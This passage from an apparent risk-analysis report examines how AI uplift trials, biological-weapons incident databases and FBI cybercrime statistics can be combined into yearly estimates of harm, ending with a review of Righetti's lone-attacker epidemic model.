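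In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons background, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, each of which would guarantee failure. Anthropic's threshold was an average below 1.8 errors. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the ten with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

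This measure is closer to what an attacker needs, but it is still imprecise when groups are small. In an earlier trial, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than people with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the others had three. The extra day could explain some of the difference, and so could chance.

In June 2026, Anthropic had five teams of three non-experts draft catastrophic scenarios using Claude Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from disease, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed all three teams of specialists using it. The teams finished in 16 hours work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. There was no group without AI, so the time saving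 is only the graders' estimate, and the exercise did not measure a success rate.

*Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside assessment, covers the later Mythos 5.1. The reviewers agree with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but they object that the human-run evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic reported no independent check.

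The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a planning trial with a different baseline. The trial compared novices using Reflection's Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, a rival system already on the market. Because the groups were small and one participant's result was an outlier, Reflection concluded only that neither model gives novices material uplift. Comparing two AI systems can't show whether either helps more than the internet, so that conclusion depends on the absolute quality of the plans. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

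| Study | People | What it measures | Ratio, with AI to without (95% interval) | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, main outcome | 153 novices | Completing three laboratory tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Classifiers off |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled model | Same | Success at a typical laboratory task | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | On |
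| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Score for a written plan | 2.53 (none published) | Removed |

### Attacks on a simulated network

Cyber evaluators can have an AI system carry out an attack itself on a practice network. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses one that models a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. Evaluators run the same system many times and count the runs that reach the end, which gives a success rate for the complete sequence of steps. None of the biological studies described above comes close to measuring this. The success rate doesn't measure uplift, because there is no comparison with attackers who lack AI.

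The success rate depends on the token budget, which is the number of tokens evaluators allow per run. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A system that fails within a small budget might succeed with ten times as many tokens, just as a novice who fails in a month might succeed in a year. A 30% success rate applies to the budget tested, and a criminal could use more or fewer tokens.

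These evaluations usually have few runs because each can be long and expensive. If one system finishes the range in three of ten runs, the exact 95% interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. If another finishes in six of ten, its interval is 26% to 88%. Two systems with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time, so these counts alone don't show that the second system is better. Similarly, if one source reports two successes for a system and another reports three, the difference matters little unless someone has set a limit between 20% and 30%.

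Even a precise success rate would cover only part of an attack, because every run on this range starts from the same point of entry and so doesn't test whether an attacker would get in. Anterola and colleagues estimate that separately. If a gang can enter either by tricking an employee, which works 20% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 10% of the time, and the two are independent, its chance of getting in is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%. If it then has a 30% chance of completing the rest, the whole attack succeeds 8.4% of the time. Anterola and colleagues use results from the range as a proxy for capability, and they caution that these results do not directly estimate how often real cybercrime succeeds.

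The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a gang attacks ten companies, with an independent 30% chance of success at each. If each company counts as an attempt, the gang makes ten attempts at a success rate of 30%. If the whole campaign counts as one attempt, the success rate is 97%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds. Both descriptions are right, but multiplying ten attempts by the 97% campaign rate would give 9.7 expected successes instead of three.

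### From a study's result to the success rate in the world

Volunteers are a poor stand-in for attackers, and using them could make a study's estimates too high or too low. Most of the people in Hong and colleagues' trial were undergraduates. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, and on average attended 37 of the 39 sessions. A terrorist might work much harder, or might be disorganised and give up in the first week. Ho and Berg expect laboratory trials to understate uplift if they are much shorter than a real weapons effort, or if real attackers are more determined. They expect trials to overstate uplift if the practice task is too simple, or if the researchers supply equipment that an attacker would have to find.

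Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials to pick from. They acknowledge that this left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they also simplified some tasks. Outside the trial, an attacker with the same skills and the same amount of time should therefore be less likely to succeed than the participants were. The effect on the ratio between success rates with and without AI is less clear. If AI helps with buying supplies as much as it helps at the bench, the trial understates the ratio. If AI does little for the missing stages, the ratio stays about the same while the absolute gain shrinks.

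Trial participants also don't have to avoid detection. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that, without AI, about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics could make a virus in a laboratory, and that about 33% would be caught or stopped before an attack. About 0.67% could therefore both make a virus and avoid being stopped. If AI tripled the laboratory figure to 3% and left detection unchanged, the combined figure would also triple, to 2%. But it would rise by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2, and an estimate of yearly harm would use the smaller rise. A longer effort in the laboratory might also give the police more time to notice, in which case detection would change with AI too.

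Studies that remove a model's safeguards can overstate how often attackers would succeed with the released version. Anthropic removed them in its trials to find out what its models could do at worst, so the success rate should be lower for a model released with safeguards. How much lower depends on how long the safeguards delay attackers, which Clymer and colleagues treat as a separate measurement. A trial with safeguards on provides little evidence about open-weight models.

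Participants also don't always make good use of the AI system. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In Anthropic's protocol trial, Mythos Preview working as an agent averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by the people it was helping. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at the cell-growing task, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. As people become more skilled with these tools, the success rate could rise even if the model stays the same.

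### Why each stage depends on the stages before it

Most studies test one stage of an attack, or a few. Multiplying the stages together, as Murray and colleagues do, gives the right answer only if each probability takes success at the earlier stages as given. For two stages, A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose researchers test two stages, A and B, on separate groups of novices, and 30% pass each. Multiplying gives 9% who would pass both. But if the same talented 30% would pass both, the true figure is 30%. If A takes patience and B takes quick improvisation, and nobody has both, it is zero. The two separate results fit any of these cases. Anterola and colleagues define each of their probabilities as conditional on the earlier phases, so their product is exact even if the phases depend on one another. But to estimate those probabilities properly, researchers would still have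 to observe the later phases in people who had got through the earlier ones.

In the laboratory trial, 53 of the 77 people in the AI group (68.8%) grew cells, and four of those 53 (7.5%) went on to complete the other two core tasks. In the internet group, 42 of the 76 (55.3%) grew cells, and five of those 42 (11.9%) completed the other two. Overall, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed all three tasks. AI seems to have helped people grow cells, but among those who did, a smaller share of the AI group finished the remaining tasks.

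This may be chance, since it rests on groups of four and five people, or it may be a selection effect. If AI helps some weaker people pass the first stage, the group that reaches the second stage is weaker on average, and its pass rate can fall even if AI makes no one perform worse. A researcher who looked only at the second stage would wrongly conclude that AI made things worse. Comparing the groups at the end of the whole sequence avoids this problem because it includes everyone the researchers randomly assigned.

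Researchers who test stages separately usually give participants correct inputs for each one, because otherwise an early failure would leave nothing to measure later. In the trial, participants did not carry their own products from one stage to the next. An attacker's second stage starts with whatever the first produced, including any unnoticed flaws, which makes success harder in a real attack than in a test of separate stages. However, people who reach the later stages tend to be more talented, which makes success easier, and nobody can know in advance which effect is larger.

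### How long someone must try before it counts

The success rate also depends on how long people keep going, and so on how much work counts as an attempt. Righetti's 1% for people with a science degree is an average over many people, most of whom would presumably give up. In a made-up example that gives about the same figure, of every 100 such people who put in a month of work, 32 last at least three months, 16 at least six, and 8 a year. Nobody succeeds in less than three months. The success rate is 0.8% among those who stop between three and six months, 3.5% among those who stop between six and twelve months, and 7% among those who last a year.

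Sixteen of the 100 people stop between three and six months, eight stop between six and twelve, and eight last the year. Expected successes are therefore

16 × 0.8% + 8 × 3.5% + 8 × 7% = 0.97

This is about 1% of the people who started. The success rate per attempt, however, can be anything from 1% to 7%, depending on the minimum amount of work that the definition requires:

| Minimum work for an attempt | People who count, per 100 who put in a month | Success rate per attempt | Expected successes counted |
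|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 100 | 0.97% | 0.97 |
| Three months | 32 | 3.0% | 0.97 |
| Six months | 16 | 5.3% | 0.84 |
| One year | 8 | 7% | 0.56 |

Any row can be used to calculate the yearly total, provided that the attempt rate and the success rate count the same people. The last two rows leave out some successes by people who stopped earlier, which have to be added separately. Mixing rows produces large errors. Multiplying 100 starters by the 7% rate gives seven successes, about seven times the correct number. Multiplying the eight people who last a year by the 1% rate gives 0.08, about a twelfth of the correct number.

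The 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory trial total 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. The trial's success rate should therefore be paired with a count of people who put in roughly that much effort in a laboratory that somebody else has equipped. Clymer and colleagues count people who put in at least two weeks, so their count would include many who did less than the trial's participants.

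AI might also change how long people persist. Suppose that, in the made-up pattern, encouragement and quick answers from an AI system keep all 16 people who reach six months going for the full year. Expected successes then rise from 0.97 to 1.25 per 100 starters, an uplift of about 1.3, even though nobody's chance of success at any given duration has changed. Hong and colleagues could not have measured this effect fully, because they paid people to keep coming back. A study that let participants quit freely would capture it better, but would lose the measurements of everyone who left.

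## How often do people try, and does AI change that?

Turning a success rate into a yearly figure requires a count of attempts that meet the minimum amount of work the success rate assumes. For biological weapons, public records support anything from about one relevant attempt every twenty years to several a year, depending on what counts as relevant. For cybercrime, the FBI now receives more than a million complaints a year, but these mostly come from victims, and failed attacks rarely enter the totals. The evidence that AI has changed the number of attempts in either area is mostly indirect.

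### Recorded attempts with biological weapons

Researchers at the University of Maryland maintain the main public record, a database of events in which terrorists, insurgents, cults or other non-state actors sought or used CBRN weapons. Anyone can query part of it through the *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*. Using a 2024 version, Righetti counts 581 attempts to obtain such a weapon, of which 263 succeeded. Lone individuals seeking biological agents account for 48 of the attempts and 10 of the successes.

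The 10 lone "successes" are probably people who used or tried to use an agent, whether or not it hurt anyone. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a slightly later version of the dataset with 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. His breakdown by ideology labels the share of events that were attacks "success %". Attacks make up 48% of all events in Binder's count, close to the 45% that Righetti treats as successes. For biological agents, the share is 21% in Binder's count and 20% in Righetti's.

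About 132 of Binder's events involved biological agents, and half of those involved a toxin, which is a poison made by a living organism, such as ricin from castor beans. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so they can't start an epidemic. Binder finds no attack or attempted attack since 2011 that used a biological agent other than a toxin.

An analyst who is worried about engineered viruses therefore has to narrow the count, and each step of narrowing changes the attempt rate:

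| What counts as an attempt | Recorded cases | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-state actor, usually with an ideological motive, seeking or using a biological agent | About 132, 1990–2024 | 3.8 |
| The same, but only attacks and attempted attacks | 28, 1990–2024 | 0.8 |
| Lone individuals seeking a biological agent | 48, 1993–2024 | 1.5 |
| Lone individuals seeking an agent other than a toxin | 13, 1993–2024 | 0.4 |
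| The same, with at least some university education | About 6.5, 1993–2024 | 0.2 |
| Actors who might have sought a pandemic agent if they could | About 2.5, 1970–2024 | 0.05 |

The first two rows follow from Binder's counts and the others from Righetti's. The fifth row includes a half case because the education of about half the people is unknown, and Righetti assumes that half of the 13 had been to university. The last row relies on Rose Hadshar's compilation of organisations that pursued CBRN weapons. She judged which of them would have chosen a pandemic agent if biology had made it feasible, and found one strong case, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. She counted these as about 2.5 cases in all.

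The highest rate in the table is about eighty times the lowest. Righetti defines an attempt as at least a month of serious, sustained effort, but none of the rows matches that definition because the public record rarely shows how long someone worked.

Righetti cites Carus (2001), who found 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists interested in a biological weapon. In eight of them, the terrorists acquired one. That is about one case of interest every seven years, far below the rate in the first row of the table. The rates differ partly because the counts cover different periods, with Binder's events increasing rapidly in the early 1990s, and partly because the researchers counted different things as interest.

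Counting only attacks with CBRN weapons also gives a much smaller number than counting all pursuit of them. A predecessor of the Maryland database, introduced in *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019), lists 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Breaking taboos*, an article on why insurgents seek these weapons, reports that only 224 of those events involved the use of a weapon, and that the better-known Global Terrorism Database misses plots to use them.

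The main database covers ideological actors and leaves out most ordinary criminals, including the people behind four of the five toxin attacks on American presidents since 2012. Binder's team started a separate criminal database and found 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, of which about 29 involved biological agents. Adding those 29 or so would nearly double the recent yearly count in the table's first row, but they all involved toxins, so the count of people seeking a virus wouldn't change.

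### What the record leaves out

Attempts that end early leave little public record. Only three events in the database are "proto-plots", plans at the earliest stage, and Righetti thinks that is an undercount. American police forces don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes that they stop locally, and some choose not to publicise them. Righetti found about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin. Nobody outside government can check that figure, but if it is right, more than 95% of cases are missing from the public record.

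Some countries also report much more than others. The United States accounts for 21% of events and 35% of the identified individuals, and Binder thinks its open courts are the most likely reason. Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two others from 1990 to 2024.

Another difficulty, which the Chinese case shows, is that a few groups produce many of the events. Binder links the three main surges in attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. A dozen attempts by one cult are evidence of a single decision to seek such weapons. The database therefore supports less precise estimates than 593 independent events would.

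Missing failures make the number of attempts (N) look too low and the success rate (p) look too high. Suppose the database includes all 10 successes by lone individuals seeking biological agents but only one in five of the failures. The 38 recorded failures would then represent 190 actual failures, and the true figures would be 200 attempts with a 5% success rate, not 48 attempts with a 21% success rate. Both pairs multiply to 10, so the expected number of successes is still correct. The estimate goes wrong when a researcher takes N from the database and p from another source. Multiplying the 48 recorded attempts by a 5% success rate from a laboratory trial would give 2.4 successes, about a quarter of the true number.

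### How many people want mass harm

Because few attempts are on record, Righetti also estimates their frequency from the number of people whose beliefs could motivate one. Using polls and the relative size of online communities, he estimates that about 450,000 Americans (range 100,000 to a million) hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmental beliefs whose extreme versions could justify an epidemic. He assumes that 2% to 8% of them support the extreme version. Each year, between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of these extremists would act violently, and 10% to 50% of their attempts would aim to cause a pandemic.

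The median result is 0.1 attempts a year by American adults, with a 90% range from about 0.006 to 1.7. The mean is 0.46, because a few of the simulated combinations of assumptions produce very high rates. Expected harm is an average, so it depends on the mean, and using the median attempt rate would understate it nearly fivefold.

Righetti compares this with several other routes to the same number. Each gives a rate per person, which can be applied to the roughly 20 million people with a science or engineering degree whom he treats as potential lone attackers:

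- The database's lone individuals with some university education imply one attempt per 100 million people a year, or 0.2 attempts a year.
- Hadshar's cases imply about 0.04 a year.
- Recorded plots to assassinate American presidents, which Righetti regards as roughly as rare as epidemic terrorism, imply 0.05 a year.
- The median of the belief-based calculation implies 0.01 a year.
- A survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters implies two a year.

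The highest of these is about 200 times the lowest. Righetti trusts the survey least because two respondents gave a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 150 attempts a year even among the world's roughly 150,000 people with a laboratory biology PhD.

In an appendix, Righetti averages the results of the incident-based and belief-based methods and estimates one attempt per billion people per year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in five billion. For 20 million people, that is one attempt every 50 years, although he writes 25 years. His risk model uses a rate about thirty times higher for the same group.

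### What thirty years without a success can prove

Righetti, citing Tin and colleagues (2022), reports that terrorists have never succeeded with an infectious pathogen, by which he means the kind that could cause an epidemic. This puts only a loose upper limit on the past yearly rate of successes.

If successes arrive at a steady average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in 30 years is exp(−30r), by the earlier Poisson formula. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/30, or 0.1 a year. In general, zero events in n years gives an upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

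| True rate of successes per year | Chance of no success in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (one every 5 years) | 0.2% |
| 0.1 (one every 10 years) | 5% |
| 0.03 (one every 33 years) | 41% |
| 0.01 (one every 100 years) | 74% |
| 0.001 (one every 1,000 years) | 97% |

Thirty quiet years are good evidence against a rate of one every five years, but they hardly help to choose between one a century and one a millennium. Someone who started out thinking those two rates equally likely would then give the lower one a 57% chance. It would take about 3,000 quiet years to rule out rates above one a millennium with 95% confidence.

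The bound also applies to N × p, not to N alone. If 1% of attempts succeed, a limit of 0.1 successes a year allows up to ten attempts a year, far more than most of the estimates above. The bound also depends on the past success rate. If AI raised that rate from 1% to 5%, the same ten attempts a year would produce an average of one success every two years. A clean record before AI therefore doesn't show that the risk with AI is low.

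Adding a few ambiguous cases doesn't help much in estimating the attempt rate. If only Aum Shinrikyo counts as a serious attempt to seek a pandemic agent between 1970 and 2024, the exact 95% interval for the rate is 0.0005 to 0.1 a year. If all seven of Hadshar's cases count, the interval is 0.05 to 0.26 a year and the best estimate is seven times higher. Whether to count the other six depends on a judgement about what those groups would have done in circumstances that never arose.

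All of these calculations assume a steady rate, which terrorism rarely has. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West went from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. He also mentions studies suggesting that media reports of suicides and public shootings prompt imitation. One successful or widely reported biological attack could raise N for years, and an average over the quiet period before it would then be a poor forecast.

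### Cybercrime has many victims and few counts of attempts

Cybercrime has the opposite problem, because there are plenty of events but the sources mainly record the ones that hurt somebody. The FBI's internet crime centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). Complaints rose 17% from 2024 and reported losses rose about 26%, so the average loss per complaint rose by about 7%, to roughly $20,700.

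Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* notes that these complaints concern suspected crimes, so some may come from people who lost nothing. More often, the totals are too low. The FBI received just over 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. It warns that many victims leave out downtime, lost business and repair costs (Security Point Break, 2026). An analyst who estimated h for ransomware from these complaints would get a figure far below what the attacks cost.

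Surveys of victims can reach people who never complained to the police. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 earlier estimates, then combined a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, each scaled up to the whole world, with global spending on cybersecurity. Their estimate of about $500 billion a year, which Anterola and colleagues use, includes victims' direct losses, the cost of responding and the cost of defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damage to reputation. It is about thirty times the $16.6 billion that the FBI recorded for 2024, partly because it covers the whole world and counts more kinds of cost.

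Spending on defence doesn't fit the formula N × p × h very well, because companies pay for security whether or not anyone attacks, and better security may reduce the number of successful attacks. If fear of AI led companies to spend $50 billion more on security, and attackers did nothing differently, the estimate of harm would rise by 10% with no change in N, p or h. This is one reason Anterola and colleagues treat the $500 billion as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

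Estimating attempts from losses also requires a success rate. If each of the million complaints in 2025 were one success, and one attempt in a thousand succeeded, criminals would have made a billion attempts. If one in 100,000 succeeded, they would have made 100 billion. The complaint total is equally consistent with both numbers. Today's expected harm is the same in either case, because N × p is the same, but the difference matters for a forecast. A 17% rise in complaints could come from more attempts, a higher success rate or more victims willing to report, and the total alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

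The FBI publishes one figure for attempted theft. Security Point Break reports that in 2025 the FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which tries to stop stolen money before criminals can withdraw it, handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million. The thieves may have kept about 42% of the money. But this rate covers only victims who were deceived and reported it in time for the team to act. It leaves out everyone who deleted the email, so it is much too high as a success rate for all attempts.

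When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one type of attack, their answers varied much more on the number of actors, the attempts each makes and the damage than on the chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attacks has no upper limit. Still, uplift studies leave out the parts of the formula on which the experts' answers varied most. The spread also grew as the experts considered AI systems able to solve harder benchmark tasks.

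### Whether easier weapons attract more attackers

Attempts to use biological weapons may be rare because few people want to kill indiscriminately, or because the people who would use them find them too hard to make. AI could lead many more people to try if difficulty is the limit, but few if the limit is motive, however much it helps them.

Righetti collects evidence for each. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, and a contagious virus would kill their own supporters too. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. Righetti also cites Parachini and Gunaratna (2022), who found that COVID-19 didn't seem to make biological weapons more prominent in either group's thinking, even though the pandemic had shown how much harm a new virus can do.

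On the other hand, many people attribute the lack of attacks with infectious agents to the difficulty of making them, and lone attackers usually choose simpler plots. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed said Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with mail bombs to bring down industrial society, might have pursued viruses if they had had access to modern biology. Almost all of his interviewees agreed that exceptionally few people want to cause an epidemic. It is therefore hard to predict how AI would change the attempt rate, since a handful of people like these could double it.

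Skill may make people more willing to try. In the survey of experts and superforecasters, the typical answer was that someone with a laboratory biology PhD is about 100 times as likely to attempt an epidemic weapon in a given year as someone with a science degree. If skill caused that gap, AI that gave novices skill would make some of them more willing. But PhD students may just be more aware that such weapons are possible. Access may matter too, as the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher who already had access to the bacteria. When 11 experts and forecasters reviewed Righetti's model, four thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise and two thought the opposite.

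Righetti's model assumes that people with a science degree become twice as willing to try if AI raises their laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%. This doubling is a guess about a reaction that nobody has observed.

Potential attackers also respond to what they believe about their chances, which may be wrong. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did no better on the main outcome than novices without it, but a person reading news about AI and bioweapons wouldn't necessarily know that. If publicity doubled attempts from two a year to four while the success rate stayed at 1%, expected successes would double from 0.02 to 0.04 a year, even though an uplift study would correctly find no uplift.

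Some newcomers to biological weapons would be people who already planned violence by other means. Binder has the best evidence on such switching, although his cases mostly show people moving away from CBRN weapons. Of 32 plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, 12 led to a later plot with conventional weapons. A British couple turned from ricin to a homemade bomb in 2016. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by the Islamic State dropped its plan for a chemical attack, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft and, when that failed, went back to the chemical plan. Both cases show attackers choosing weapons according to what they think they can manage, though neither is evidence about AI.

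If AI makes biological weapons look more manageable, some conventional attackers could switch to them, and there are far more conventional attackers than biological ones. Suppose that one in a hundred of the roughly 15 jihadist attacks a year in the West during the 2010s had been a biological attempt instead. That would have added 0.15 attempts a year, three times the lowest rate in the table of recorded cases.

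The extra harm would be smaller than the harm from the extra biological attempts, because each attacker who switches also gives up a conventional attack. Suppose a bomber whose attack would kill five people on average switches to the made-up weapon that kills 1,000 people when it works. Expected deaths rise from five to ten at a 1% success rate and to 50 at 5%, but fall to one at 0.1%. A yearly estimate that covers only biological harm would include all of the new risk without subtracting the deaths the bombing would have caused.

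### Lasting longer and attacking more often

AI can also raise the number of attempts without adding attackers, by keeping people going or by letting each of them attack more often. Whether persistence affects N or p depends on how much work counts as an attempt. In the earlier made-up case, AI kept 16 people rather than eight going for a full year. If an attempt counts after one month of work, the success rate rises and N stays the same, but if it counts only after a year, N doubles and the success rate stays the same.

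There seems to be no public evidence on whether AI keeps would-be attackers from giving up. Older data suggest that many attackers have time to persist. Smith and colleagues (2015), cited by Righetti, found that lone terrorists went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, and 80% went more than a year. It is unclear how much of that time they spent working on an attack. The 32 abandoned plots show that some people give up, and Binder suspects that other attackers considered CBRN weapons and dropped the idea without leaving a record.

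Automation matters most in cybercrime. If a criminal spends 100 hours on each attack and AI takes over 80 of them, the criminal can carry out five times as many attacks in the same working time. The remaining 20 hours, perhaps spent negotiating with victims and moving the money, limit any further increase until AI can do that work too. The possible increase is much smaller for biological weapons. If reading and planning take 20 of every 100 hours and laboratory work takes the rest, AI that did all the planning would allow only 1.25 times as many attempts, unless automated equipment took over the laboratory work as well.

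Criminals may lose part of this gain as they run out of easy targets. If the number of attacks rises fivefold and the additional attacks hit companies with better defences, the average success rate will fall, so successes will rise less than fivefold.

Murray and colleagues cite 2025 reports by Anthropic and by Hao and colleagues that AI systems gave malicious actors meaningful help with cyberattacks. These reports establish that attackers use AI, but they can't establish how many more attacks took place as a result, because that requires knowing what the attackers would have done without it. In the nine cyber scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, increases in the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the success rate and the damage all contributed to the added risk. These results come from estimates by experts and by language models imitating experts, and the language models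 often predicted smaller increases than the experts did.

The FBI's 2025 report is the first in the centre's 25 years to include a section on AI-related scams. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints and almost $893 million in losses, or 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average AI-related loss, about $40,000, is nearly twice the average for all complaints, perhaps because AI makes scams more effective, or because criminals use it for the kinds of fraud that already paid best.

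These complaints equal only 15% of the year's increase in the total. Even if every one of them described a scam that wouldn't otherwise have happened, most of the growth would have another cause. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* puts total complaints at 288,000 in 2015, which implies average growth of about 13% a year, only slightly slower than the 17% rise in 2025. But victims often can't tell whether AI wrote the message or chose the target, so the AI category could be a large undercount. Without earlier figures for the same category, nobody can say how fast it is growing.

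### Monitoring and bans

Developers can reduce attempts by watching for misuse, banning accounts and reporting users to the police. Someone who fears exposure may never start, or may stop before doing enough to count as an attempt. But a banned user can turn to another company's system or to an open-weight model that nobody monitors, and a determined attacker may be delayed by only a few days. Nobody appears to have publicly measured how many people give up because of monitoring and how many switch systems.

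Evidence from before AI is suggestive at best. Binder observes that surges and declines in abandoned and interrupted plots seem to line up with periods of stronger enforcement. The most recent wave, from 2015 to 2020, contained 36 such plots. But more police work both discourages plotters and uncovers more of those who remain, so recorded plots can rise while real attempts fall. AI developers' reports of misuse will have the same weakness, since a company that doubles its monitoring staff will probably ban more accounts even if misuse stays constant.

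Monitoring also works only where someone is looking. Righetti describes an illegal biology laboratory in Reedley, California, that authorities found through a building code violation, without knowing beforehand that it was a laboratory.

Deterrence can also push attackers towards other weapons. Binder raises the possibility that a government might sensibly avoid steering a plotter away from a CBRN weapon if the plot is likely to fail or the police are likely to discover it, since the plotter might then turn to a bomb that works. That reasoning depends on the CBRN weapon remaining hard to make. If AI raised the success rate enough, the government would most need to stop the plots it could previously have left running.

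## How is a measured uplift converted into yearly risk?

A trial can show how much an AI system raises the success rate, and the incident record gives a rough attempt rate, but a yearly figure also needs numbers that nobody has measured. Some researchers estimate each missing number and multiply them all together. Others ask experts to judge the yearly risk directly.

### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

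Righetti, who works at the research organisation GovAI, did the multiplication for one threat: an individual, or a group of up to five, who makes a virus that spreads between people. The attacker takes no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic, in his definition, kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His formula has six factors:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

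In N × p × h, the attempt rate N is the number of people times the share who try, the success rate p is the product of the laboratory, operational and epidemic terms, and the harm per success h is the deaths per epidemic. Righetti assigns values to the factors separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and other people who could pay for the equipment.

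Righetti estimates the number of people mostly from education statistics. About 435,000 Americans earn a relevant bachelor's degree each year. Multiplying by 25 graduating classes, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to scale up to the world gives about 23 million, and Righetti uses 20 million.

Laboratory success is the share of people who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if the police did not intervene. His interviewees disagreed strongly. Some thought even a trained biologist would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. He chose 20% for laboratory biologists, 1% for science graduates and 0.1% for the rest.

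Operational success means overcoming the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as suppliers who screen orders and the police. As a rough start, Righetti assumes four obstacles with a 30% chance of failure at each, which leaves about a 24% chance of passing all four. He compares this with other difficult crimes. Of 32 known plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War, 6% at least injured the target, while 78% of a sample of elaborate heists succeeded. He then adjusts his estimate upwards, because people who have already managed the laboratory work are probably unusually capable.

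He estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that known designs could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, but he uses about 20%. He bases deaths per epidemic on the history of natural outbreaks. Most of the estimates he compares give an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, or 0.4 million to 1.1 million if events that kill more than 100 million people are excluded. He uses 2.5 million.

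Righetti then supposes that an AI system passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete the whole laboratory procedure in three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average, whereas teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier RAND exercise. He does not account for safeguards.

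| Factor (without AI, then with AI) | Laboratory biologists | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Operational success | 67%, 67% | 26%, 26% | 26%, 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |

The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

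The planning test changes none of the numbers in the table. Help with planning should raise operational success, but the many people who can now make a virus are less able on average than the few who could before. Righetti assumes that these effects roughly cancel out. He doubles the share of graduates and other people who try, because he expects better odds to tempt more of them, but doesn't change the share of laboratory biologists who try.

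Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. Among the six experts alone, it rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, a threefold increase compared with Righetti's sevenfold. All 11 had read a draft of his reasoning first, so their broad agreement with him is weaker support than independent agreement would be.

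### Inconsistencies in the published figures

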